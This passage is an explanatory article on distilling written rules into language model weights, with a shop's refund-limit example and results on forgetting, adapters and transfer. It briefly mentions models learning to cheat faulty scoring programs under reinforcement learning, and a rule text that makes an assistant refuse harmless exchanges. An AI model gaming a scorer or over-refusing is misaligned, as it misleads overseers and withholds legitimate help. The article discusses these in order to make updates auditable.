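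The shop would need similar coverage, with plenty of training messages that ask for refunds between $50 and $75, where the two limits disagree.

The choice of teacher also matters. In repeated prompt baking, the model from the previous round, with the new text in its prompt, becomes the teacher for the next. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, point out what this leads to if every round works perfectly. After i rounds with texts c₁ to cᵢ, the model's reply y to a question q has the probability

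Pᵢ( y | q ) = P₀( y | q, c₁, …, cᵢ )

where P₀ is the original model. The final model behaves like the original with all the texts in its prompt, including the outdated ones. The shop's assistant would act as though it had read a $50 limit and then a $75 limit.

This would explain why order can matter. In preliminary tests, Bhargava and colleagues baked in a statement that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race, then one that he was dropping out. Baking them in the opposite order produced a different model. Order seemed to matter less for texts that didn't contradict each other. The researchers give no figures and don't say which statement the model ended up reflecting, so the experiment doesn't show that the latest rule overrides earlier ones.

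A teacher already trained on the old limit may also give bad training targets. In the earlier estimate, an assistant trained on the $50 limit still forwarded about half of all $60 refunds after reading the $75 rule, and a student that copied it would do the same.

Snell and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the same teacher throughout, so the old rule doesn't affect the new targets. But the teacher's prompt then has to contain all the current rules. If the shop gave the original model only the new refund rule, training would make the assistant behave more like a model that was never given the three-sentence limit.

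### What happens after twenty updates

The most detailed measurements of repeated updates concern facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last update, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts.

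| Training method | Correct answers on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one statement, repeated | 1% |
| Off-policy context distillation | 13% |
| On-policy context distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy context distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples per fact | 46% |

On-policy training again did less damage than off-policy training, but the model still lost most of the earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning did best here when it used varied examples, including applications of each fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

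A second experiment trained a model on one fact and then on ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. If rules behave like facts, whether the model keeps the shop's hazard rule depends less on how carefully the shop trained that rule than on how it trains everything it adds later.

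Reducing the overlap between updates didn't help much. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to distill the whole current rulebook into the original weights after every change. The shop's model would then never have more than one round of distillation, but each change would require a full training run. When the texts are too long for one prompt, Snell and colleagues distill them together by summing a separate loss for each text.

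Another option is to train one adapter per text. Zheng and colleagues compared this with repeatedly updating a single adapter, testing both on questions about up to 300 passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, the repeatedly updated adapter ended up giving no exact answers, while the model without an adapter scored 13.5%. Separate adapters scored 43.3% when the researchers supplied the right one and 36.3% when a program chose. Putting the right passage in the prompt scored 78.2%, so separate adapters prevented the forgetting caused by repeated updates but were still much less accurate than using the text itself.

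### Unloading an adapter and undoing a merge

An engineer can remove a separate adapter by unloading it, and the system can also do this for individual messages. Zheng and colleagues load an adapter, look at the probabilities p for the first token of the answer, and calculate their entropy,

H = − Σ p(x) · ln p(x)

which is low when the model is confident. If H is above a threshold, they unload the adapter and let the original model answer.

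On a common-sense test unrelated to the stored passages, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 47.8% by itself, 37.3% with an adapter always active and 45.6% with this switch. The adapters were also trained to work from the original model's stored results for the question, so switching doesn't require processing the question again. The entropy test suits documents that answer particular questions, but it would probably work poorly for the shop's rules, which can apply whether or not the model is confident.

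Merging an adapter BA into weights W replaces W with W + BA, and W can't be recovered from the sum alone. An engineer who saved the adapter can subtract it, apart from rounding errors, and one who saved the original weights can go back to them. Neither is enough if the model has been trained further since the merge and the engineer wants to keep that training.

Suppose the first update taught the assistant to send refunds over $50 to a human, and the second raised the limit to $75. The assistant already sent $80 refunds to a human, so the second round of training did not change how it handled them. Subtracting the first update would remove that behaviour, and the assistant might approve an $80 refund even though both sets of rules forbid it.

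Overwriting a rule may not remove it completely either. When O'Neill and colleagues trained facts by repetition, the final model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median of these cases, the fact's statement still kept 69% of the probability increase it had gained from training. A later change might bring such a fact back into the answers, although they didn't test this. Someone who needs an instruction gone, for example for legal reasons, should go back to weights that never held it.

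Unloading the shop's adapter removes all three rules at once, but one measurement suggests that removing a single rule might sometimes be possible. Swadha and colleagues tested parts of the adapter that checks the inventory before winning. The complete adapter won 90% of 60 development games and followed the rule in every win. With only its changes to the attention matrices, it won 77% but followed the rule in 7% of games. Most of the rule was in the small network that follows attention in each layer. This is one rule in one adapter, and they had to know the rule to find it, but it shows that a rule and a general skill don't always occupy the same weights.

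### Moving instructions to another model

An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so one trained for Qwen won't load on Llama. Customers usually can't attach an adapter to a model that a company offers only as a service. Written instructions can be given to any model, although each model may follow them differently.

Swadha and colleagues had an agent write a skill from a Qwen2.5-7B adapter, then gave the skill to two other models. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 5.2% to 54.5%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 2.2% to 66.4%. Part of this came from fixing badly formatted commands, which almost any skill would do. A skill written without the adapter also transferred well, so the advantage came from having the skill as text, not from deriving it from the adapter.

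Adding a short written skill to an adapter's prompt can improve its results, but a long one can hurt them. A 148-word skill raised the adapter's success rate from 81.3% to 85.8%, while an 847-word skill lowered it to 71.6%. The adapter was trained without such text, and Swadha and colleagues think a long skill takes the model too far from its training conditions.

When the shop replaces its model, it can't reuse the old adapter. It has to distill the rules again and repeat the tests, so the original text and the test messages are more useful in the long run than the adapter.

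### Writing every update as text first

Weights would be easier to inspect if every change to them began as a readable text. One proposal would do this in two steps:

1. Search for a text that raises the model's score on a set of tasks when it is in the prompt. A language model can suggest edits, and a program keeps the versions that score best.
2. Distill the text into the weights with on-policy training, then move on to the next set of tasks.

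The proposal is meant to replace reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores. Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the weights directly, so a model can learn to cheat a faulty scoring program without anyone having written the cheat down. The proposal instead uses the score to optimize the text, which a person can read, edit or reject before it is trained into the weights. If the best-scoring text for the shop's assistant said "approve every refund, because happy customers leave better ratings", an engineer could delete the line.

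Some evidence supports the first step. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, which improves a text using written comments instead of a single score. It outperformed specialised reinforcement learning methods at designing molecules and optimising prompts. But a text found by search may still be hard to judge, because an engineer can read a rule, such as one to refuse refunds on Tuesdays, without knowing why it raised the score.

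*Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) comes close to the second step. Its method, SKALD, distills 1,926 written skills into a single model, with a median of five training problems per skill. The teacher is the same model with the skill in its prompt. Skills don't always help, so SKALD includes a filter meant to drop the cases where they didn't. The teacher changes as the student trains, so the same text could have a different effect early in training than late.

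Evidence on fidelity weakens the claim that the text describes the update. In the experiments of Ichihara and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, some texts raised the student's score without teaching it their content, so an engineer who read them would have misunderstood what the model learned. The behavioural adapters of Swadha and colleagues kept only about half of their documents' benefit, so an update can also do much less than its text suggests. If updates are merged one after another, later ones may erase earlier ones, and the collected texts would then no longer describe the model.

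Some skills also can't be taught well through text. The ALFWorld adapter that Swadha and colleagues trained on expert games won every test game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object. The small base model lost a quarter to a half of those games when it was given the best text skills instead. On a fee calculation task, an adapter trained on 2,000 examples scored 69.8%, while the base model scored about 53% with the best skill. A stronger model scored 95.8% with the same kind of skill. The base model had the right instructions but couldn't carry them out, and distilling its own prompted behaviour would have copied the errors. So the proposal would probably not replace reinforcement learning where a model needs practice.

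Its main advantage is that an engineer can test the prompted model before changing any weights. If a text makes the assistant refuse harmless exchanges, the engineer can see this while the text is still in the prompt. After distillation, the engineer can compare the prompted and distilled models rule by rule. The engineer can also give an agent access to the model before and after the update, without showing it the text, and ask it to describe the difference. Such an agent found the hidden ALFWorld rules in most sessions. If its description contains something that isn't in the text, the engineer has a reason to hold back the update. The agent can only report behaviour it happens to trigger, so a change in how the assistant handles a smoking battery, for example, could still go unnoticed.
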